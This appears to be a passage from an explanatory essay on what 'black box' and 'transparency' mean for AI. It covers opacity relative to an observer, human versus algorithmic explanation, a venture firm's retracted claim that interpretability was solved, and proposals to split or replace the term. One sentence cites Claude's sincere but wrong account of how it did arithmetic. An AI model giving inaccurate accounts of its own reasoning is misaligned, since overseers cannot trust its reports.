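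By this account, "the model is a black box" is incomplete, like "the shop is near", because it doesn't specify an observer. It also helps to say how much that observer can understand. *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* accepts that the term depends on the observer but keeps it on the grounds that machine-learning models are black boxes "relative to us". That defence is reasonable when "us" includes the developers, but weak when a bank's engineers understand a lending formula and only the borrowers don't.

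A system that is opaque to everyone can also become less opaque over time. Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable, until Chris Olah and others began systematically trying to look inside them. Describing that kind of progress requires a scale of understanding rather than a choice between "black" and "white".

### Whether people demand more of machines than of each other

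Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in Geneva that brains are opaque too. Nobody understands another person's brain neuron by neuron, he said, yet people can follow rules and explain why they think something. Salvaggio partly agrees, but replies that people outside the industry don't know which rules the models follow.

John Zerilli and colleagues developed the comparison between algorithmic and human decisions in "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?" (2019). They reviewed evidence that human decisions are much less transparent than people think, and worried that regulators would hold algorithms to a standard that no judge or doctor could meet.

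In a well-known experiment reported in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. Their explanations were sincere but probably wrong, much like Claude's claim to have carried the 1.

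Zerilli and colleagues propose explaining algorithmic decisions with the sort of reasons that people give each other. A judge who refuses bail might say that the defendant has fled before and is likely to do so again, and nobody expects the judge to describe the brain processes behind the decision. Likewise, a rejected borrower might need to know that the bank's model gave most weight to two missed payments, and would gain little from a description of the model's layers.

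This is good advice about what to tell the borrower, but it doesn't justify trusting the machine as much as the judge. Courts require reasons that others can check against the law and the evidence, rather than relying on a judge's self-knowledge, and a higher court can overturn the decision. People also know roughly how other people go wrong, whereas a model can fail on a case that every human would find easy. One model may decide millions of cases, so a single hidden fault can do more harm than one prejudiced official. In 2022 the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that a double standard is justified in some situations, and automated transport was one of their main examples.

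Belrose and Pope's own argument also gives a reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. They point out that researchers can reset a model and repeat an experiment exactly, which psychologists can't do with a person. A bank can run its model on the same application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's age, but a loan officer would remember the earlier applications. When a test is easy to run on a model but can't be run on a person, it makes sense to require it only for the model.

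### "Closed box" and other substitutes

Ashby used "black box" as a neutral term that could apply to a bicycle, but in discussions of AI it is usually a complaint. Some authors also avoid the term because they object to pairs such as "blacklist" and "whitelist", in which black stands for the bad thing and white for the good one. They write "closed box" or "opaque box" instead, and "open box" or "clear box" for the opposite.

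Wartime engineers took the name "black box" from the cases that held their equipment, so there is little historical evidence that it began with race. But the objection is about how the words affect readers today, and their origin doesn't settle that.

"Closed box" suggests that somebody shut the box and could open it. That suits a bank's secret formula, but calling an open-weight model like DeepSeek's R1 a closed box is confusing, because anyone can download its weights. "Opaque box" avoids this problem and is only slightly longer than "black box". A writer who uses either term still has to specify what is hidden and from whom.

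### The claim that the problem had been solved

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, made a stronger claim in a November 2023 letter to President Biden and later in written evidence to the UK Parliament. It said that advocates of AI safety rules often pointed to the "black box" nature of models, but that recent advances had "resolved" the issue, ensuring the integrity of open-source models. The signatories of the letter to Biden included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen.

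Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, repeated the claim to a US Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) said that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", but he didn't identify the advances. Anthropic's researchers had made some real progress that autumn by finding meaningful features in a language model with a single layer, though the models that worried legislators had many layers and were far larger.

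Casado's argument depended on the claim that the black-box problem had been solved. The statement opposes restrictions on open-source AI on the grounds that open software is safer, because thousands or even millions of people pore over each line and find the flaws. That describes ordinary source code fairly well, at least for popular programs. But a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which volunteers can't read line by line. Publishing the weights lets people test and retrain a model, but unless the black-box problem has been solved, they can't check it as they would check a program.

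Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of models, rejected the claim. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as saying that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *Lies and deception* (2024), co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, quotes the team's head as calling it "massively against the scientific consensus".

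Two signatories then conceded that the claim was wrong. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect", but added that the issue didn't matter much to him. When pressed, Casado acknowledged that it was untrue. According to *Lies and deception*, he still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page several months later, and neither he nor the firm answered a request for comment. These accounts come from critics of the firm, but they agree that Casado backed down, and one quotes Carmack directly. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that, as far as its writers know, no signatory has asked either government to correct the record.

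Later research does not support the claim. In January 2025, more than 20 researchers, including Nanda and several people from Anthropic, published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of unsolved problems in their field. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Nanda described his team's job as taking "mysterious black boxes" and trying to understand them.

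Andreessen Horowitz still campaigns for open models. In July 2026 it signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter arguing that open-weight AI can strengthen competition, extend American leadership in technology and reduce risk. A start-up that builds a product on a downloaded model adds to competition even if nobody there can explain the model's weights.

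## The case for dropping the word transparency, and the case for keeping it

Some researchers think "transparency" is so confusing that people who study how to explain AI should stop using the word. In *Explainability in Artificial Intelligence; towards Responsible AI*, an article in a French reference work for engineers, Racoceanu, Ounissi and Kergosien (2022) say they no longer use the term, which they call "both ambiguous and irrelevant here" (publisher's machine translation).

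They note that transparency seems to be the remedy when people criticize intelligent systems as black boxes, but that the word can mean either invisibility, as when a change is "transparent to the user", or total visibility, as when people can read a program's source code. They add that people often have full access to the structure and weights of even the neural networks that seem most opaque, which is enough to reproduce their results. Explaining how such a network works still takes a lot of constructive work, which they compare to understanding source code without comments, the notes programmers write to explain what each part is for.

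This passage contains two independent arguments. The first is that the word "transparency" is ambiguous, so readers may pick the wrong meaning. The second is that it is irrelevant, because people can have full access to a network and still be unable to explain it.

### How much harm the ambiguity does

Many words have opposite meanings. "Sanction" can mean permit or punish, but readers seldom confuse the two because the rest of the sentence usually makes the meaning clear. Context also clarifies most uses of "transparent" to mean invisible. If a server change is described as "transparent to users", readers will usually understand that users shouldn't notice it, rather than that they will receive a report about it.

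The two meanings cause confusion when both make sense in the same context. Suppose a hospital's contract requires updates to a diagnostic model to be "transparent to clinical staff". The supplier's engineers may think they have to install updates without anyone noticing, while the hospital meant that they must tell staff about every update. The engineers could then change the model without telling staff and believe they had kept to the contract.

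In research on explaining AI, people are more likely to confuse access with understanding, since both involve seeing into the system. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025), a survey of the field, says that a system can be transparent but not interpretable. A few lines later it lists interpretability as one of three parts of transparency, which would make a system that nobody can interpret at most partly transparent. The survey appears to use "transparency" to mean openness in the first passage and something that includes understanding in the second.

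In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) describe this as a general problem with suitcase words. They took the term from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who applied it to words such as "consciousness" and "emotion". Their main example from machine learning is "interpretability". Researchers use it for unrelated methods and goals, so two researchers who seem to be answering each other may be writing about different things.

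Another of their examples is "generalization". In the technical sense, a model generalizes if it does well on new cases of the kind it was trained on. People also use the word more loosely, to mean doing well in a different population or setting. A model trained on one hospital's patients might do well on new patients there but fail at another hospital, and anyone who confuses the two meanings will overestimate the model.

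Lipton and Steinhardt also warn that researchers can conceal a lack of progress by redefining an unsolved problem as an easier one. "Reading comprehension", for instance, was once a grand challenge for AI but came to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets. "Transparency" could be misused in the same way, since a company that can't explain its model could publish a system card and truthfully report progress on transparency.

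They still think suitcase words can be useful in everyday speech and as names for broad aims, and that "artificial intelligence" may be a good name for a university department. The confusion arises when people use them in technical arguments. By this standard, Racoceanu and colleagues were right to drop "transparency" from a technical article, but a city council could still have a transparency policy as long as the policy spelled out the duties.

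Public debate may also be less confused than the research literature. Smith and colleagues found that users, builders and policy experts had similar ideas of what transparency should achieve, mainly accuracy and privacy. But participants chose from a fixed list, so the survey is better evidence of shared aims than of agreement on whether a particular system is transparent. A system could be accurate and protect privacy even if nobody outside the company knew anything about it.

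### Whether access makes the word irrelevant

Someone can see every step of a calculation and still lack an explanation of the result. Pégny and Ibnouhsein (2018), in *Quelle transparence pour les algorithmes d'apprentissage machine ?* ("What transparency for machine-learning algorithms?"), repeat an example from the computer scientist Gilles Dowek. If you multiply 12,345,679 by 36, you get 444,444,444. Anyone can check the working, but it doesn't explain why every digit is a 4. The reason is that 12,345,679 × 9 is 111,111,111 and 36 is 4 × 9, which somebody has to discover because it doesn't appear in the ordinary working.

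Comparing a neural network to uncommented code probably understates how hard the network is to explain. A programmer reading someone else's code can usually assume that each line is there for a reason, and variable names often give hints. A network's weights have no names, and no programmer chose them individually.

Greif makes a similar point by comparing a painting with a text. A single brushstroke can represent an object, but a letter of the alphabet has no meaning of its own, and someone who learned only the letters would know little about the language. Greif thinks the basic operations of a computer model are like letters. Researchers could know how each one works and how it interacts with the others and still not understand the model as a whole.

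But Greif also cites a definition by which transparency is highly relevant to explaining AI. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the parts that matter for knowledge. The process is transparent if the person can break it down into steps that are acceptable individually and in combination. By this definition, researchers who explain a network make it more transparent, so the argument that transparency is irrelevant works only if the word means access.

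This makes the two arguments awkward to combine. Anyone who calls the word irrelevant must have a particular meaning in mind, and once they state it, the word is no longer ambiguous. A better argument would take the meanings one at a time. An article about methods of explanation has little need for the invisibility, access or disclosure senses, and it can use "interpretability" for the understanding sense, so it can do without "transparency". That is enough to support Racoceanu and colleagues' claim, since they call the word irrelevant "here", in an article about explanation.

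Access still matters to many people who want explanations. Racoceanu and colleagues say that networks "often" give full access, which is true for a hospital researcher who trained the network or downloaded its weights. Most researchers don't have the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so however good their methods, they couldn't repeat the experiment in which Anthropic's team replaced the model's Texas features with California ones.

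Racoceanu and colleagues still use "black box", although they call it pejorative. They warn in their abstract that without effective explanations, machine-learning techniques "will remain a black box for users". This use is fairly clear because it specifies who can't see inside.

### Keeping the word by naming an ideal

Mei and colleagues, including Lipton, agree that "transparency" is too "overburdened" with different meanings to express precise policy aims or guide research. But they keep the word and try to say what ideal transparency would be. They begin with seven definitions from different fields. The table applies each one to the software described earlier, which interviews job applicants through a chatbot and ranks them.

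| Field | What transparency means | What the software's maker might provide |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Disclosing any meaningful information about consumers' data in language they understand | A plain summary of the personal data the software uses |
| Data collection | Disclosing collection methods and privacy policies in a way consumers understand | A notice that the chatbot records the interview |
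| Data processing | Disclosing clearly how the system processes, stores and uses consumers' data | A statement of how long it keeps transcripts and what it does with them |
| Reproducibility | Disclosing the information needed to reproduce the system's performance | The test data and settings behind its accuracy figures |
| Intelligibility | Disclosing relevant functions and limitations in a way stakeholders understand | A warning that the software often misjudges short answers |
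| Interpretability | Explaining the system in a way that helps people understand how it works | An account of how it turns answers into a ranking |
| Fairness | Disclosing how the system represents and treats different groups | The average ranking of applicants in each age group |

Six of the seven definitions are about disclosure, and none of the seven uses the invisibility sense. The six differ mainly in which facts people should receive. The maker could satisfy the data-collection definition with a short privacy notice, without telling applicants anything about why they came last.

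For Mei and colleagues, ideal transparency lets people decide for themselves whether a system and its decisions deserve trust. The information should be "user-appropriate", meaning that the recipient can understand its content, style and level of detail. It should also be "user-centered", meaning that it helps explain what users see when they use the system, and "honest", meaning that it is true, as complete as necessary, and not intended to deceive.

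An explanation can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If the maker sent the last-placed applicant a list of the software's technical settings, the list might be honest, but most applicants wouldn't understand it. A paragraph written by a language model might be easy to understand and seem to explain the ranking, but be false. Mei and colleagues are also wary of explanations that show which inputs were associated with a result without showing that they caused it. Engineers may find these useful for debugging, but companies could use them to persuade people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

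They point out that the organisations that build and run AI systems choose how to explain them, and that their aims may differ from users' aims. An employer may want an explanation that encourages applicants to accept the ranking, while an applicant wants to know whether to challenge it.

Mei and colleagues' ideal suits users better than auditors, because the thousands of rankings that a regulator needs wouldn't explain what any one applicant saw. They include regulators among the people with an interest in transparency, but they value documents about training data mainly because these help developers describe their systems honestly. They also say that the details needed to reproduce a system's results may not be relevant to its users. Someone who used the ideal as a complete definition could undervalue evidence that helps users indirectly.

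They also propose that AI conferences ask researchers to say specifically what they mean by transparency. This would be useful whether or not people accept the ideal. An author could often do it in a sentence, and readers could then tell whether two papers contradict each other or are about different things.

### Saying it without the word

Steven Byrnes proposed a stricter rule during the argument over whether neural networks are white boxes. His *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* asks everybody to "taboo" the terms "black box" and "white box", which means making their points without using either one. Byrnes was tired of arguing about the terms and had become convinced that different fields use them differently.

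Byrnes suggested replacing the terms with the two plain statements mentioned earlier, that it might take decades to explain why a language model wrote "apple", and that developers can see and adjust all of its weights. Programmers can usually explain the behavior of ordinary software, such as the Linux kernel, much faster, often within minutes. Some bugs take years to understand, but Byrnes says people tell stories about them partly because they are so rare. Byrnes thought neither statement was enough on its own to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI, but that people could use both in a larger argument.

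One advantage of a plain statement is that people can find out if it is wrong. Anthropic's work on the "Austin" prompt counted against the claim of "decades". It would be harder to say whether that work refuted the claim that language models are black boxes, because that claim doesn't specify how much anyone can explain or how long it would take.

Under Byrnes's rule, a writer gives up a term without adopting a substitute and so has to state the facts. Racoceanu and colleagues write about "explainability" instead of "transparency", but a reader can still ask what "explainability" means. The disadvantage of Byrnes's rule is length, since a paper that mentions the same problem forty times needs a short name for it.

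People can also give up the goal of complete transparency while keeping the word. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) argues that it is unrealistic to expect every mechanism in an AI system to be visible and understandable to everyone, and that even this would not be enough to make the system ethical. It recommends that institutions manage opacity instead of treating it as a failure. Someone who accepts this argument could still use "transparency" for the information that institutions should provide.

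### Splitting the word into parts

Pégny and Ibnouhsein keep "transparency" as a general heading and divide it into four notions: loyalty, fairness, explicability and intelligibility. An algorithm is loyal if, as far as its supplier knows, it does what the supplier tells users it does. A navigation app would be disloyal if it secretly chose routes that passed particular shops. An algorithm is fair if its results don't discriminate against part of the population. They give the example of an unfair Boston app for reporting damaged roads, which favoured wealthier neighbourhoods because more people there had smartphones and used the app.

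An algorithm is explicable if its supplier can give all users, whatever their education, a clear idea of how it works and what it does. It is intelligible if its designer can understand it and check that it has the desired properties. Pégny and Ibnouhsein treat intelligibility as the foundation of the other three, because a supplier must understand an algorithm to explain it, describe it honestly and prevent unfair effects.

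This seems right for explicability but too strong for loyalty. Loyalty, by their definition, depends on what the supplier knows, so a supplier that doesn't understand its model can be loyal by saying so and accurately reporting what it has observed. Fairness is also an odd part of transparency, since a city could openly publish an unfair rule. The division is still useful, because it shows that someone who demands a "transparent algorithm" may be complaining about dishonesty, discrimination or a lack of understanding, and each needs a different remedy.

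In *The Meanings of Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Greif separates technical requirements, ethical and political demands, and standards for what people should be able to know. Greif argues that the standards must be clear before anyone can meet the requirements or demands. For instance, a law giving people a right to understand a decision will be hard to apply until somebody decides what counts as understanding it.

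*Transparency of What?* instead divides transparency by what people can see. "Use transparency" covers an algorithm's goals and uses, "data transparency" covers the sources, processing and quality of its data, "model transparency" covers how the model works, and "decision transparency" covers the reasons for its decisions. According to the paper, methods from explainable AI, the field that develops explanations of AI systems, are meant to improve the last two. Replacing "transparency" with "explainability" everywhere would therefore leave out use and data transparency. For example, a claimant who doesn't know that the city uses an algorithm to set welfare payments won't think to ask for an explanation.

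Hayes, van de Poel and Steen define transparency as being about something in particular, for a certain audience and purpose, rather than by a fixed list. The information must be available, accessible, understandable and relevant. Their definition doesn't specify who reveals the information.

Some authors prefer to keep the concept broad. Andrada and colleagues want designers to consider all the varieties of transparency, including invisibility in use. Larsson and Heintz prefer "transparency in AI" to "algorithmic transparency", which they think people use more broadly than the words suggest. They cite a report on algorithmic transparency in which only one of the seven things to address was specifically about algorithms, and the others included data, goals and outcomes. They also want a term that connects computer scientists who explain models with researchers who study accountability.

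The best argument for a wide concept of transparency is that explaining a model leaves some problems unsolved. Larsson and Heintz mention that personalised results make it hard for regulators to detect discrimination. Suppose a website shows adverts for well-paid jobs mostly to men. A woman could get an accurate explanation of every advert she saw and still not know what she had missed. To detect this, a regulator would have to compare the adverts that many people saw.

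*Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) adds that the way people receive an explanation can matter as much as its content. It cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists trusted visual explanations too much and failed to notice when models went wrong. The paper also supports better education to improve literacy, its term for people's ability to understand AI, but warns that a policy based on literacy can shift responsibility from companies to users, who then have to educate themselves about every system they encounter.

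A broad concept like transparency is useful for naming a field or making sure that a policy leaves nothing out. It is less useful for judging a particular system, because a company that does well on only one part of transparency can still call its system transparent.

### "Explainability" and "interpretability" are ambiguous too

People who replace "transparency" with "interpretability" or "explainability" will find that researchers disagree about those words as well. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reports that some authors distinguish between the two, while others use them interchangeably or treat the difference as unimportant. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 people from industry and academia said the two were interchangeable, and 10 thought interpretability meant understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of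 its output in a particular case. The sample is small, but the disagreement matches the one in the literature.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) found that some authors had combined the words into phrases such as "interpretable explanations" and "explainable interpretations". It says that researchers pursue incompatible goals under the name of explainable AI, and that this has made the field itself a black box. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, suggest a social reason for the confusion. They argue that the field serves partly to absorb outside criticism and so make AI easier to accept. If they are right, better definitions alone won't settle the disagreement.

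The disagreement has practical consequences in medicine. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of AI that analyses tissue samples, says the distinctions matter when researchers compare methods or document evidence that a model works, and when a regulator asks what a claim about a model means. If the maker of a cancer-detection model calls it "explainable", the regulator may not know whether this means that pathologists can see which cells raised the score or that engineers can follow the calculation.

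However, "explainable" and "interpretable" are less ambiguous than "transparent". Hardly anyone would call an update "explainable" because users didn't notice it, or call a model "interpretable" just because they could download it. Switching to either word therefore prevents some serious misunderstandings, but it leaves open whether an explanation has to match what the model did. Pégny and Ibnouhsein say that a plausible but false explanation doesn't make an algorithm explicable, but a supplier with a looser definition could say it does.

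More precise terms can also cause problems if there are too many. Pégny and Ibnouhsein warn that researchers could invent separate kinds of intelligibility for the whole model, its parts, the steps of its calculation and so on, until they had trouble communicating. Pégny and Ibnouhsein prefer one main distinction, between understanding a procedure in general and understanding a particular output.

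Smith and colleagues draw on a theory that groups often disagree at first about what a technology is for, before settling on one interpretation. They suggest that people may not reach a single agreed meaning of transparency in generative AI, because the same systems are used for medicine, education and creative work, whereas a bicycle has relatively few uses.

### Laws that already use the word

Another objection to dropping "transparency" is that laws already use the word. California's SB 53 has it in its official title, and the EU's AI Act uses it for several duties. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the AI Act, treats transparency as an "umbrella" term that includes explainability. Companies and lawyers need the word to find and cite these rules, and "explainability" would poorly describe a duty to tell applicants that they are talking to a chatbot.

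But people can cite the AI Act without relying on the vague word "transparency". A company complying with Article 50 has to know what it must tell people and when, and it can instruct its staff to do so without mentioning transparency. A researcher who says that a method "improves transparency under the AI Act" should say which duty it helps a company meet.

The law hasn't made "explanation" a clear term either, so lawmakers can be vague without using the word "transparency". Racoceanu and colleagues attribute much of the current interest in explainability to duties to explain automated processing in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and less to technical breakthroughs. Larsson and Heintz describe a dispute among legal scholars over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of a decision and when they could use it. Mei and colleagues say that the GDPR's demand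 for "meaningful information" left lawyers and engineers unsure what it meant.

If researchers stopped using the word, they might also have less influence on what it means in law. Busuioc and colleagues want to reclaim it, so that companies can't satisfy demands for openness with their own explanations. Aula and Erkkilä worry that technical meanings of the word are displacing its democratic and economic ones. Their concern could even be a reason for engineers to use other words for their methods, so that citizens could use "transparency" for public scrutiny.

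### Three claims rewritten

Byrnes's rule also works for "transparency". A writer can replace either term by saying what is revealed, who reveals it, to whom, and why. Suppose the developer of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro advertises it as "fully transparent". It would be more precise to say, "We let anyone download the weights, so that outsiders can run and test the model. We don't publish the training data."

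Readers can check the first sentence by downloading the weights, and they learn from the second what is missing. The new version also doesn't suggest that anyone understands how the model works. But the developer loses a good slogan. If the developer also answers researchers' questions and reports faults quickly, "transparent" might have been a fair description of its general conduct, which would now take several more sentences to describe.

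A campaigner might say that "the algorithm behind the city's welfare payments must be transparent". They could instead say: "The city must tell claimants the main reason for each decision so they can appeal. It must also give an independent auditor the rules, code and past decisions so the auditor can check whether the system underpays any group."

This version makes clear who must do what, and a court could decide whether the city had done it. It also treats claimants differently from auditors, who need much more information. Pégny and Ibnouhsein point out that someone refused a benefit usually wants a short answer, such as that the benefit is only for couples with more than two children, and doesn't need a detailed explanation of administrative law.

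But the longer demand leaves things out. If the problem turned out to be the city's contract with the software company, the original short demand might have covered it, but the longer one wouldn't. The short demand is also easier to agree on, because claimants, lawyers and open-data campaigners might all sign it even if they disagree about what the auditor should receive.

The third claim, "large language models are black boxes", could become "Even with all the weights, people, including the developers, can so far explain only part of how a large language model produces its answers, so developers can't rule out dangerous behaviour just by inspecting the model." The question of who reveals the information doesn't apply here, because nobody has the full explanation. The other questions still help the writer say what is unknown, to whom, and why it matters.

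The new version separates what nobody knows from what companies keep secret, so a company couldn't use it as an excuse for hiding a system prompt, which its staff wrote and can read. But it is much harder to remember than "black box", and it will need updating as interpretability research advances, because "part" may no longer be right in a few years.
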